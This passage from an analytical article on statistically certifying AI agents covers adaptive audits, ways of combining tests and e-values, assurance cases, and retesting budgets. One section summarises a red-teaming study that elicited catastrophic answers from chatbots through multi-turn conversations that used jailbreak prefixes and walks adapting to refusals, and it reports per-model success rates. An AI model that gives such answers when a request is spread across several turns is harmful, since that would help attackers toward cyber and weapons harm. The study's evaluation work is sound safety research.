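The expected estimate is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30, which is exactly 25%. Poor predictions would spread the four estimates more widely but would not change their average.

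The best selection probabilities for a single round are proportional to the size of the prediction errors, which are unknown beforehand. The main experiments therefore use a rule that needs no labels. The prediction depends on how widely the large model under evaluation spreads its probability over the possible answers, and a smaller model answers the same questions. The rule favours questions where the large model seems sure but the small one disagrees, and questions where the two agree but the large model is unsure. Every remaining case keeps at least 40% of its chance under a uniform draw, which prevents extreme weights.

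Since each round's estimate has the correct expected value regardless of earlier results, the evaluator can bet on it to build a confidence sequence. The experiments split a 5% error level equally between two sources of uncertainty. One half covers labelling only part of the pool, which sets the betting threshold at 40 (1/0.025), and the other covers the difference between the pool and the population it came from. The allowance for that difference depends only on the pool's size, and is about 0.6 percentage points either way for 68,000 cases and 7 points for 448. It is valid only if the pool is a random sample from the operating distribution and the model was fixed before the pool was drawn. For a curated benchmark, the interval describes only performance on that benchmark.

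The savings were large on three benchmarks: SST-2 (film review sentiment), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and AG News (news article topics). The tests used six pairs of models, with large models of 67 to 72 billion parameters or a similar mixture model, and small ones of 7 or 8 billion. The table gives the median number of labels needed for an interval five percentage points wide.

| Benchmark (pool size) | Standard betting interval | New interval without predictions | Full method |
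|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (68,221) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (115,700) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (127,600) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard interval. Much of this reduction comes from accounting for the finite pool and the outcomes already known, which the method in the middle column does with uniform sampling and no second model. Predictions and guided selection together reduced the number of labels by a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News.

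In a synthetic test, the newer method's final interval missed the true rate 2.1% of the time, within the nominal 5%. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval repeatedly regroups the cases based on the labels it has collected, but its published proof assumes a fixed grouping. The newer method's guarantee covers only the interval. The point estimate may be slightly biased if an evaluator stops because the results look precise enough.

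The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of model runs, because the selection rule in the main experiments needs the large model's answer to every question in the pool. This is useful when doctors or lawyers have to grade the answers, but much less so when an agent's runs cost more than grading them. An interval five points wide is also too wide for many certificates. For example, an agent that fails 2% of the time would need a narrower interval to show that its failure rate is below a 5% limit.

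### Audits that look for a failing subgroup

Many developers test more loosely, assembling 10 to 50 cases, trying whatever looks suspicious, and stopping when they feel satisfied. They don't record the probability of selecting each case, so they cannot estimate a failure rate from the results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examine what such an audit can establish instead.

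A failure mode here is a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's accuracy falls below a target q. The *model's null* is the claim that no failure mode exists. In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup based on earlier results, draws a random case from it, and scores the system's answer. If the model's null is true, accuracy is at least q in every subgroup the auditor may choose, so a bet that accuracy is below q has no expected gain in any of them. The auditor therefore needs neither weights nor a sampling plan.

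If the target accuracy is 85%, the auditor might bet that the true accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row raise the wealth above 20, which lets the auditor reject the system at an error level of 5%. If the auditor has found a subgroup with 60% accuracy, reaching that verdict should take somewhat under 20 cases.

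At first, an auditor rarely knows where to look, and early bets on sound subgroups lose money. Zhou and colleagues therefore try four versions of the bet. The simplest keeps the same accuracy throughout, as above. Another adjusts the accuracy to the answers so far. The other two divide the stake among many possible starting times, so that early losses do not wipe out the money reserved for later.

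The random draw within the subgroup is essential. An auditor who writes one very hard request and tests only that has not sampled from a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases. When a person or a language model writes the test cases, Zhou and colleagues advise auditors to describe the result as a finding about the writer's mix of cases, because the failing subgroup may be rarer in real use. One of their own auditors skips the random draw and picks the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This does no harm in their simulation, because a sound system there has an accuracy above the target on every question. A real system, however, could meet the target in every large subgroup and still fail on a few isolated questions.

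### What it takes to pass

A passing verdict needs its own test, because failing to show that a system fails does not show that it passes. The null hypothesis of this test, the *auditor's null*, is that the particular strategy used to choose tests will have found a failure mode by case m, the audit budget, and will keep selecting failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this audit.

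The passing bet starts at case m and is in the opposite direction. With a target of 85% and a bet on 95%, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each wrong answer divides it by 3. Reaching 20 takes 27 right answers in a row, so with a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass is at case 66. Each wrong answer means about ten more right answers are needed.

Zhou and colleagues prove that starting before case m would be pointless. Suppose a test passed systems before case m more than 5% of the time in audits that were not going to find anything. A second audit could select the same subgroups up to case m − 1, then find a failing subgroup and keep testing it. The auditor's null is true in the second audit, but the results before case m look exactly like those of the first, so the test would wrongly pass the system more than 5% of the time. Before case m, the power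 of any valid test is therefore at most its error level. The headline claim that 20 cases can be enough applies to condemning a system. With a budget of 40 cases, a system cannot meaningfully pass that early.

The auditor can run both tests at the full 5% level instead of splitting the 5% between them. If no failure mode exists, the auditor cannot have settled on one, so the two null hypotheses are never true together. At most one verdict can therefore be an error, and the test that produced it limits the chance of that error to 5%.

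But both null hypotheses can be *false* together, when a failure mode exists and the auditor does not find it. For example, the refund agent gets only half of its disputes right, and disputes are 10% of requests, so it should not pass a test that requires 85% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of requests. An auditor who keeps sampling from all requests, without singling out disputes, sees 94.1% right answers. The passing bet needs about 75 cases on average once it starts, while the condemning bet has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding. If testing continues long enough, the agent passes at least 95% of the time. None of these passes counts as an error, because the auditor's null hypothesis was that the strategy would find a failure mode, and it did not.

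The two null hypotheses become exact opposites only for a strong enough auditor. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the selected subgroups eventually settles below the target. With such a strategy, as m grows without limit, the system passes the ideal audit exactly when it has no failure mode. They note that many standard learning methods are consistent, and recommend combining one with expert knowledge. But consistency only describes behavior with unlimited data. It can't be used to calculate how likely an auditor is to find a problem within 40 cases, and the theorem doesn't quantify the chance of false certification for a finite budget.

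The choice of m should reflect what a pass is supposed to mean. One suggestion is to set m to the number of attempts a typical user might make when trying out the system, and to use a larger m for risky uses or rare failure modes.

### Strong and weak auditors in practice

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions, with simulated answers instead of a real model's. Zhou and colleagues assigned an accuracy to each combination of subject and educational level, then drew right and wrong answers at random. The target accuracy was 85%. Biology and physics always met it. Chemistry, which had 187 of the questions, was given an accuracy range of 25–40%, 50–75%, 60–77% or 92–96%, only the last of which met the target. Each audit ran 100 times, with a budget m of 40 and up to 250 labeled questions.

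An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the flawed system within 15 to 25 questions. The adaptive auditor had to learn where the weakness was from the text of the questions, using small neural networks that it retrained after every label. Of its four bets, the one that both adjusted the accuracy and allowed for a late start found failure modes most often.

Two auditors that fixed their sampling plans in advance did much worse, frequently passing flawed systems. One sampled evenly across known subgroups, and the other used 30 extra questions before the audit to learn where to sample. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness. When chemistry was sound, every auditor passed the system at a high rate, but the adaptive ones needed substantially more questions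 because they kept testing the group that looked weakest and took longer to show that it was not failing. The results were similar with budgets of 10 and 70.

The second experiment audits a real language-model pipeline that reads hospital notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing, substance use and family contacts. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, so an audit of average accuracy could have approved it. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 of the 28 fell below the target. Agreement was lowest for recognising high-priority patients (58%) and patients' contacts (68%).

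Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, so a failure mode has to span at least two. The two worst together make up 7.1%, with an average agreement of 63%. The adaptive auditor was not told how accurate each category was, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. Across 40 repetitions of up to 400 comparisons each, auditing with the same bet as before rejected the pipeline most often and with the fewest labels, except for an auditor told in advance which categories were weak.

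The evidence is still thin because the first experiment uses simulated answers, the second covers one pipeline, and all the auditors are algorithms, although people design many real audits. These limits matter little for a failing verdict, whose guarantee holds for any strategy that samples subgroups properly. But how informative a pass is depends on the auditor's skill, which nobody has yet measured.

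### How licensing exams for people handle it

Adaptive tests for people are decades old. The US licensing exam for nurses, the NCLEX, became adaptive in April 1994, and soon afterwards more than 180,000 candidates a year were taking its two versions, according to *Investigation into Decision Rules for NCLEX Candidates Who Run Out of Time* (Julian and Bontempo, 1996). The computer follows a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one.

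The share of right answers therefore means little, as it does for an auditor who hunts for hard cases. If the questions match the candidate's ability, strong and weak candidates both get about half of them right. Examiners correct for this with the difficulty of each question rather than its selection probability. In the Rasch model, a standard one for such exams, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

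1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A candidate who gets half the questions right at difficulty 1 has an estimated ability of 1, while the same score at difficulty −1 gives an estimate of −1. If the computer picks each question using only earlier answers, the selection rule does not enter the likelihood.

Choosing questions from earlier results works if the examiners know how difficult each question is and if one scale of ability describes all candidates reasonably well. The exam includes unscored questions (15 out of at most 265 for registered nurses in 1996) so that examiners can try out new material on real candidates. The second condition is harder to meet for AI systems, because two models with the same average score can fail on quite different questions. Difficulties measured on last year's models also may not hold for a new one.

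The nursing exam also limits what the computer can adapt. According to slides from NCSBN, the council of nursing boards that runs it, every candidate's test in a related adaptive exam follows the same content plan, regardless of the test's length or the candidate's ability. The computer can change the difficulty of the questions but cannot spend the whole exam on a candidate's weakest subject.

NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains how the exam reaches a pass or fail result. Usually the computer stops once it is 95% certain that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. If it has not reached that certainty after the maximum number of questions, it drops the 95% requirement and passes anyone whose final ability estimate is at or above the standard. A separate rule covers candidates who run out of time. The maximum is now 150 questions, according to the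 preparation company Archer Review's *How does computer adaptive testing (CAT) work*. A video transcript, NCSBN's *NCLEX Exam* (2013), describes a candidate whose interval still included the passing standard at the 250th question, then the limit.

Near the standard, the maximum-length rule raises the error level well above the 5% that the 95% rule suggests. A candidate just below the standard has nearly an even chance of getting a final estimate above it and passing. The maximum-length rule makes sense if wrongly failing a nurse is about as bad as wrongly passing one. But an auditor who used it for AI agents would certify almost half of those whose failure rates lie just above the limit. To keep the error level at 5%, the auditor has to refuse the certificate when testing ends without enough evidence.

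## Combining results from different tests

Few organisations would release an agent after a single test. Before the refund agent goes live, one team may check its decisions, another may check how it handles customer data, and a third may try to trick it into paying out money. Each team can use a valid procedure and report its error level, but the conclusion that the combined results support depends on how the tests overlap and on the rule for turning several verdicts into one certificate.

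### How much a second test adds

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that an unsafe system passes two tests:

P(passes both) = P(passes test 1) × P(passes test 2, given that it passed test 1).

Suppose 20% of submitted systems are unsafe, and each test passes 10% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe. Test 1 passes 20 of these and 760 of the 800 safe ones, so 2.6% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If test 2's errors are independent of test 1's, it passes 2 of the 20 unsafe systems and 722 of the 760 safe ones, which reduces the unsafe share to 0.28%. If test 2 repeats test 1, for example by sending the same prompts to the same grader, all 780 systems pass again and the share stays at 2.6%.

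Most pairs of tests fall in between, often because some faults are hard for any test to find. Suppose four-fifths of unsafe systems have crude faults, which each test misses 2% of the time, and the rest have subtle faults, which each test misses 42% of the time. Each test still misses 10% of unsafe systems overall. But most of the unsafe systems that pass test 1 have subtle faults, so test 2 misses 36% of them. About 7 unsafe systems then pass both tests, and the unsafe share is 1.0%, more than three times the figure for independent tests.

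An auditor who wants to know what test 2 adds therefore has to measure its miss rate on unsafe systems that test 1 has passed. Showing that this rate is below 5% with the zero-failure rule takes 59 such systems. Test 1 passes only one unsafe system in ten, so the auditor would need to start with about 590 unsafe systems.

Evaluators can safely multiply the error levels of two tests if both examine the same claim on independent fresh samples from the operating distribution. If each test has a 5% error level, an unfit system has at most a 5% chance of passing each one, whatever its faults, and at most a 0.25% chance of passing both. Evaluators also use the chain rule to estimate the probability of very rare failures, multiplying the probabilities of the stages that lead up to them, each conditional on the earlier stages.

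### When every test must pass

Suppose the company releases the refund agent only if it passes every test: wrong decisions below 5%, data leaks below 1%, and so on. The auditor can then run each test at the full error level, however many there are. If the agent is unfit, at least one of the claims is false. The agent gets a certificate only if it passes every test, including the test of that false claim, so

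P(passes all tests) ≤ P(passes the test of the false claim) ≤ α.

This proof does not require the tests to be independent.

Requiring a system to pass every test gives good systems more chances to fail. A good system passes all of ten independent tests, each with 95% power, only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the tests are dependent, the figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The 400-run audit described earlier passes an agent with a 2% failure rate 89% of the time. If the agent had to pass that audit separately in ten regions, with a 2% failure rate in each, it would pass all ten only 31% of the time. With a 1% failure rate in each, it would pass all ten about 99% of the time.

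The proof also assumes that if a system is unfit, at least one of the tested claims is false. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes how this assumption can fail. Security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but neither group checks whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. The robot may therefore be unsafe even if both groups' verdicts are correct.

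### When one pass is enough

Error probabilities add up if a single pass out of several earns a certificate. This happens when a developer submits ten versions and releases any that passes, or when an auditor accepts a pass on any of ten tests. The union bound puts a limit on the total:

P(at least one false pass) ≤ P(false pass on test 1) + … + P(false pass on test 10).

The probability of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the false-pass probabilities of the individual tests, because that sum counts every outcome with a false pass at least once. With ten tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false certificate can be as high as 50%.

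The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests. The number of runs needed per test grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For a 5% failure threshold, the zero-failure rule requires 59 clean runs for a single test, 104 per test for ten tests, and 135 per test for fifty.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried the correction on twelve settings of an image classifier. They set a 20% limit on the error rate and allowed a 20% chance of choosing a setting that exceeded it. Over 100 random splits of the data, the setting with the lowest measured error exceeded the limit on separate evaluation data 53% of the time. When they tested each setting at a twelfth of the allowed chance and chose only among those that passed, this fell to 3%. The guarantee covers all the passing settings simultaneously, so a developer may pick the fastest or the cheapest to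 run without weakening it.

### Claims in a fixed order

If the claims have a natural order, the auditor can often avoid dividing the error level. Suppose the company wants to let the refund agent approve payments of up to $20, then $100, then $500, and finally of any size. The auditor tests these four permissions in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure.

This is valid because the auditor can make a false certification only by passing the agent on the first permission in the list that it does not deserve. If the agent fails that test, the procedure ends before any later permission is tested. The chance that it passes is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves that the error probability of the whole sequence equals the chance of rejecting the first true null hypothesis. With the zero-failure rule, each permission requires 59 clean runs, compared with 86 if the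 auditor divides the 5% equally among the four permissions.

The tests can run in any order without changing the error level, but a bad order reduces statistical power. If the agent has a 99% chance of passing the $20 test and a 50% chance of passing the test for payments of any size, starting with the harder test leaves at most a 50% chance of getting even the $20 permission. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) therefore starts with short lists of recommendations that are almost sure to meet the requirement, and lengthens them until a test fails. *Learn then Test* can also split the error level among several starting points, so that one early failure does not block all the later tests.

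The auditor has to fix the order of the tests before seeing the test data, but can use expert knowledge or results from separate data to choose it. An auditor who moves the successful tests to the front afterwards is accepting a pass on any test, so the error probabilities add up again.

### Pooling evidence on one claim

Pass-or-fail verdicts discard much information when several teams test the same claim and none reaches a conclusion. Suppose two laboratories each run the refund agent 52 times without a failure and bet on a failure rate of 2%. Each ends with an e-value of about 5, well short of the 20 needed to certify. If the second laboratory used fresh cases, the auditor may multiply the two e-values to get about 25, which is enough.

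Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, give the condition for multiplying. Each e-value has to be valid given the earlier results, which means that its expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis whatever the earlier laboratories found. Then

E[E₁ × E₂] = E[E₁ × E(E₂ given E₁)] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1,

so the product is an e-value too. The second laboratory may therefore read the first one's report before choosing its bet.

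If both laboratories use the same cases, multiplying their e-values counts the same evidence twice. For example, an unfit system might have a 20% chance of an e-value of 5 and otherwise get 0. The expected value is 1, as required. If both laboratories report this same e-value, the product has a 20% chance of being 25, so an unfit system passes four times as often as the 5% level allows.

The average of several e-values is valid under any dependence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Averaging also helps a single auditor who gets several e-values by splitting one data set in different ways, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) mentions. However, an average is never higher than its largest member, so two e-values of 5 average to 5. Vovk and Wang prove that no other rule that treats all the e-values alike and is valid under any dependence can give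 a result above 1 that is higher than the average.

Independent e-values can also be combined by rules that fall between the product and the average. If three laboratories report e-values of 8, 8 and 0, the product is 0 and the average is 5.3, but the average of the three pairwise products is 21.3, which is enough to certify. Like any bet, this rule is valid only if the auditor chose it before seeing the numbers.

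P-values are harder to pool. Suppose that, for an unfit system exactly at the threshold, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product of two independent p-values is then 0.04 or less 17% of the time, so multiplying two p-values of 0.2 does not give a valid combined p-value of 0.04. Fisher's method, which dates from 1932, corrects for this and gives 0.17, but it assumes independence. If ten teams unknowingly report the same p-value and the auditor combines them this way at the 5% level, the chance of false certification is 21%.

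The average of several p-values is not a valid p-value without a correction. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) discusses doubling the average, which works under any dependence. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) describes p-values as easy to combine when they are independent and difficult when they are dependent. It describes e-values as the opposite, because the average is the rule to use for dependent e-values, while there are many rules to choose from for independent ones.

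An auditor can also convert a p-value into an e-value, for example with the formula 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, so two independent results of this strength are enough to certify. The conversion loses power, since Fisher's method would give the same pair a combined p-value of 0.001. The simpler formula 1/p is not valid, because its expected value can be infinite.

The methods above combine evidence about a single claim. If one e-value concerns wrong refunds and another concerns data leaks, a large product shows only that *at least one* of the two requirements is met. To certify the claims separately, Vovk and Wang average each e-value with every possible subset of the others, including the empty set, and keep the lowest result. E-values of 30 and 15 become 22.5 and 15, so with a threshold of 20 the auditor can certify only the first claim. A Bonferroni correction would have certified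 neither, because it requires an e-value of 40.

### One failure rate from several conditions

An auditor who tests an agent separately under different conditions can still get a bound on its overall failure rate. If condition j accounts for a share w_j of actual use (its exposure) and U_j is an upper bound on the failure rate there, then

overall failure rate ≤ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k.

The sum of the separate bounds holds whenever all of them hold. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of their error levels. An auditor with two conditions can therefore use an error level of 2.5% for each to keep the total at or below 5%.

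| | Routine requests | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 200 |
| Failures | 6 | 40 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 2.16% | 26.2% |
| Share of actual use | 90% | 10% |
| Contribution to the sum | 1.95% | 2.62% |

The overall bound is 4.6%, so the refund agent meets its 5% limit. With half as many runs and the same observed rates, the bound would be 5.5%. The method tends to be conservative because it assumes the worst plausible rate in every condition at once. The auditor must either fix the number of runs in each condition beforehand or use confidence sequences.

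The same bounds can be reused for other mixes of requests without further testing. The overall bound is 3.4% at a shop where 5% of requests are disputes and 7.0% at one where 20% are. An untested condition has an upper bound of 100% in the sum. If 1% of requests arrive in a language missing from the tests, they add one percentage point to the overall bound, and the agent no longer meets its limit.

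With the sum, good results on common requests can make up for poor results on rare ones. If the company also wants the agent to stay below 5% on disputes, it needs to require the agent to pass every test, and this agent does not meet that requirement.

*Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (Scovel and Steinwart, 2018) describes a way to combine simulated and real tests of a physical system. It treats the system's performance as the simulator's prediction plus the gap between that prediction and the real result, and estimates the average of each part separately. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so many can be used to estimate the average prediction. Estimating the average gap takes few real runs if the gap varies little. For example, if the prediction can vary by 10 units and the gap by only 1, then 1,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones are about as precise as 1,000 real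 runs alone. The test limits both the chance of certifying a system that is clearly too weak and the chance of refusing one that is clearly good enough. Its basic version requires a known limit on how much the gap can change when the inputs change. Such a limit would be hard to justify for an AI agent that behaves like its simulated version on most inputs but quite differently on a few.

### Conversations as single cases

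A conversation is a series of small tests in which each prompt may depend on the earlier replies. Failure rates for isolated prompts cannot simply be combined into a rate for conversations, because earlier turns affect later answers. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) found that models often refuse a harmful question asked on its own but answer it among other questions, even unrelated ones. Treating the turns as independent ignores this effect. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to 2% of isolated prompts, that assumption would imply that 9.6% of five-turn conversations contain at least one, regardless of which questions were asked together.

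They solve this by treating the whole conversation as one case. For each of 68 harmful goals related to cybercrime or to chemical and biological weapons, they had language models write questions connected to the goal but less openly harmful, and kept 100 of them. They linked questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a random walk through this network that visits five questions without repeating any. The walk is a Markov process, in which the probability of each next question depends only on the current question and the set of questions already used.

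Wang and colleagues drew conversations in four ways. The first picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak, a text meant to bypass the model's safeguards, in front of each with 20% probability. The second follows the links, and the third does the same but must end on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapts to the model, moving closer to the goal after an answer and tending to move away after a refusal. For each goal and method, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether the model had given a catastrophic response, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval only requires the 50 conversations to be independent draws, so the turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way.

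The table gives the median interval over the 40 cybercrime goals for three of the methods. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current systems.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the goal | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
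| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The results depend heavily on how the conversations are drawn. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower bound was about 3% with random questions and jailbreaks, but nearly 20% when the questions led towards the goal or adapted to refusals. On the chemical and biological goals, its interval was 0.1–10.6% with all four methods. Each interval applies only to conversations drawn by the same method, and a determined attacker may do better than any of these methods.

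Wang and colleagues also compared their results with asking each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound for conversations exceeded the single-question rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and method. They call this a rough comparison, and some of the gap may arise because five questions give a model more chances to fail than one. When they compared conversations with fixed five-question sequences, the gap exceeded five points in only 22 combinations.

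The study is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Even with no catastrophic response in 50 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of such responses is 7.1%. Getting that bound below 1% at the same confidence level would require 368 conversations without one, for each goal and method. The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. Six models, 68 goals and four methods give 1,632 intervals, of which about 80 could be wrong on average. A claim about all of them together would need a much stricter error level for each interval. The medians in the table have no stated error level.

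### Assurance cases

Test results are rarely the only reason to trust a system. The refund agent's operator may also cap the size of payments, have staff review complaints, and monitor changes in the mix of requests. An assurance case combines such evidence. Kapusta and colleagues define it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence," demonstrating that a claim is true. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is safe enough. Narrower claims support the main claim, each with its own evidence, such as test reports, records of the training data's sources, or security reviews.

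In this framework, the main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while operating within its defined scope. The system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in this claim and accept the case for it. The definition doesn't specify a numerical level of confidence.

An assessor can use the union bound to put an upper bound on the chance that the main claim is false. If the main claim follows from four narrower claims, and the assessor gives them a 3%, 1%, 2% and 2% chance of being false, the main claim has at most an 8% chance of being false. When one safeguard backs up another, the assessor can use the chain rule, which multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails when the first has. If staff catch 90% of wrong payments in general but only half of the kind the agent makes, the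 relevant miss rate is 50%.

These percentages are mostly judgments. Nobody has counted how often a claim such as "staff review complaints promptly" turns out to be false in similar companies. Even converting a test result into a probability that the system is unsafe requires a judgment about what share of submitted systems are unsafe. If that share were 60% instead of 20%, the chance that a system is unsafe after one pass would be 14% instead of 2.6%. Adding a measured error level to several guesses can make the total look more objective than it is.

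Even without the numbers, someone still has to judge whether the confidence is sufficient. Stating the judgments as numbers at least lets others challenge them and see which ones matter most. Suppose an assessor has seen the system pass two independent tests, but still thinks there is a 5% chance that both measure the wrong thing and reveal nothing about safety. The chance that the system is unsafe then rises from 0.28% to about 1.3% (95% × 0.28% + 5% × 20%). As long as that 5% doubt remains, further passes on similar tests cannot bring the figure below 1%. The assessor would gain more from checking whether the tests predict failures in real use.

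## Retesting after failure and certifying successive versions

A developer whose refund agent fails an audit will usually repair it and apply again. If the agent passes, the developer will sooner or later want to release an improved version, which needs its own certificate. In both cases the auditor faces a series of tests with no fixed end. An agent exactly at the threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing any one test, so over twenty independent attempts its chance of passing at least once can reach

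1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Submitting many versions at once has the same effect. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, at least one of 100 harmful candidates almost always passed, although each alone would pass less than 4% of the time. Each candidate was barely unfit, with an average score 0.0205 below the existing model's when the rule tolerated a drop of 0.02. Instead of dividing the error level among the candidates, the developer can use separate development data to choose one and test only that one. This also kept harmful releases within the 5% target, and lets the developer search through any number of candidates without making the final test stricter.

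A developer who repairs an agent after each failure cannot know in advance which versions will be tested or how many. The auditor therefore needs an error budget that covers an unknown number of versions.

### Three error budgets

deVadoss compares three schedules for an agent that loses its certificate and applies again many times. Let α* be the overall error level and α_j the level of the test at attempt j. The halving schedule sets

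α_j = α* / 2^j,

so with α* = 5%, the attempts run at 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. These levels never add up to more than 5%. By the union bound, the chance of even one false certificate therefore stays at or below 5% however many attempts there are. But the tests soon become so strict that good agents fail them too. The table shows how halving affects the audit of 400 runs with a 5% threshold.

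| Attempt | Error level | Failures allowed in 400 runs | Chance that an agent with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 9 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 7 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.00015% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 24 | 0.0000003% | 0 | 0.03% |

From the 26th attempt on, even 400 clean runs are not enough.

Resetting means testing every attempt at the full level, α_j = α*, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice. This preserves good agents' chance of passing, but after u attempts by agents at the threshold, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1 − (1 − α*)^u, which approaches 100% as u grows.

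Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, adjusts the error budget after each test result. The auditor has a budget W of error probability, called wealth, and may run the next test at any level up to W/(1 + W). If the agent fails, the wealth falls by α_j/(1 − α_j). If it passes, the wealth rises by a fixed reward of at most α*. Suppose the auditor starts with 0.0475, always risks half of the wealth, and gains 0.05 for each pass. The first test runs at 2.3%. The second runs at 1.2% after a failure, much as under halving, but at 4.6% after a pass.

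This schedule limits the share of certificates that are false, in the sense that

expected false certificates / (expected certificates + 1 − α*) ≤ α*.

If every version is unfit, any certificate is false, and the inequality limits the average number of certificates to at most 0.05. The chance of issuing any false certificate is then at most 5%, as under halving. If many versions are good, the inequality permits more false certificates alongside the true ones.

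deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 attempts, with 400 runs per attempt. Each version had a 70% chance of being good, with a failure rate of 2%, and was otherwise unfit. When the unfit versions failed 8% of the time, fewer than 0.1% of sequences contained a false certificate under any schedule, so the schedules differed only in how many good versions they certified. After the first run, deVadoss added a harder scenario in which the unfit versions sat exactly at the 5% threshold.

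| Schedule | Good versions certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Resetting | 93.8% | 23.1% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92.1% | 33.8% | 2.7% |

Resetting does better than alpha-investing in every column, but only because most versions in this simulation were good. If all 24 versions had been at the threshold, resetting would have issued 0.85 false certificates on average, and the ratio that alpha-investing keeps below 5% would have been 47% with resetting.

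Alpha-investing issued more false certificates than resetting because a series of passes builds up wealth, which lets the auditor test at levels above 5%. A developer could exploit this by collecting certificates for harmless changes before submitting a doubtful one. Starting from a wealth of 0.0475, ten trivial updates that all pass raise it to 0.5475, and the next test may then run at a level of up to 35%. The guarantee about the share of certificates that are false would still hold, but it would give little protection to users of the eleventh version.

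deVadoss suggests that the false share is arguably what a regulator cares about. That seems right for a regulator who oversees thousands of minor products. For one system that could do serious harm, the chance of ever issuing a false certificate seems the better target, and halving is not the only way to limit it. The levels

α_j = 6α* / (π² j²)

also add up to α*, but they fall far more slowly. Under the zero-failure rule, the 100th attempt takes 248 clean runs with these levels and 1,410 with halving. An auditor who makes each audit a little longer than the last can therefore keep a strict budget without turning away nearly every good system.

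Developers could escape any of these budgets by registering one agent as several products. deVadoss proposes a single budget for each firm, which the firm divides among its products as it chooses. The chance of any false certificate stays within the firm's budget as long as the shares add up to no more than that budget. But the regulator must know which firm is behind each product.

### How tolerated losses add up

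Auditors often compare an updated version with the current one and tolerate a small loss, because no amount of data could prove that two versions are exactly equally good. Suppose the refund agent fails 2% of the time and updates are allowed to add up to half a percentage point each. Six updates can then raise the failure rate to 5%, even if the auditor never makes a mistake. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before.

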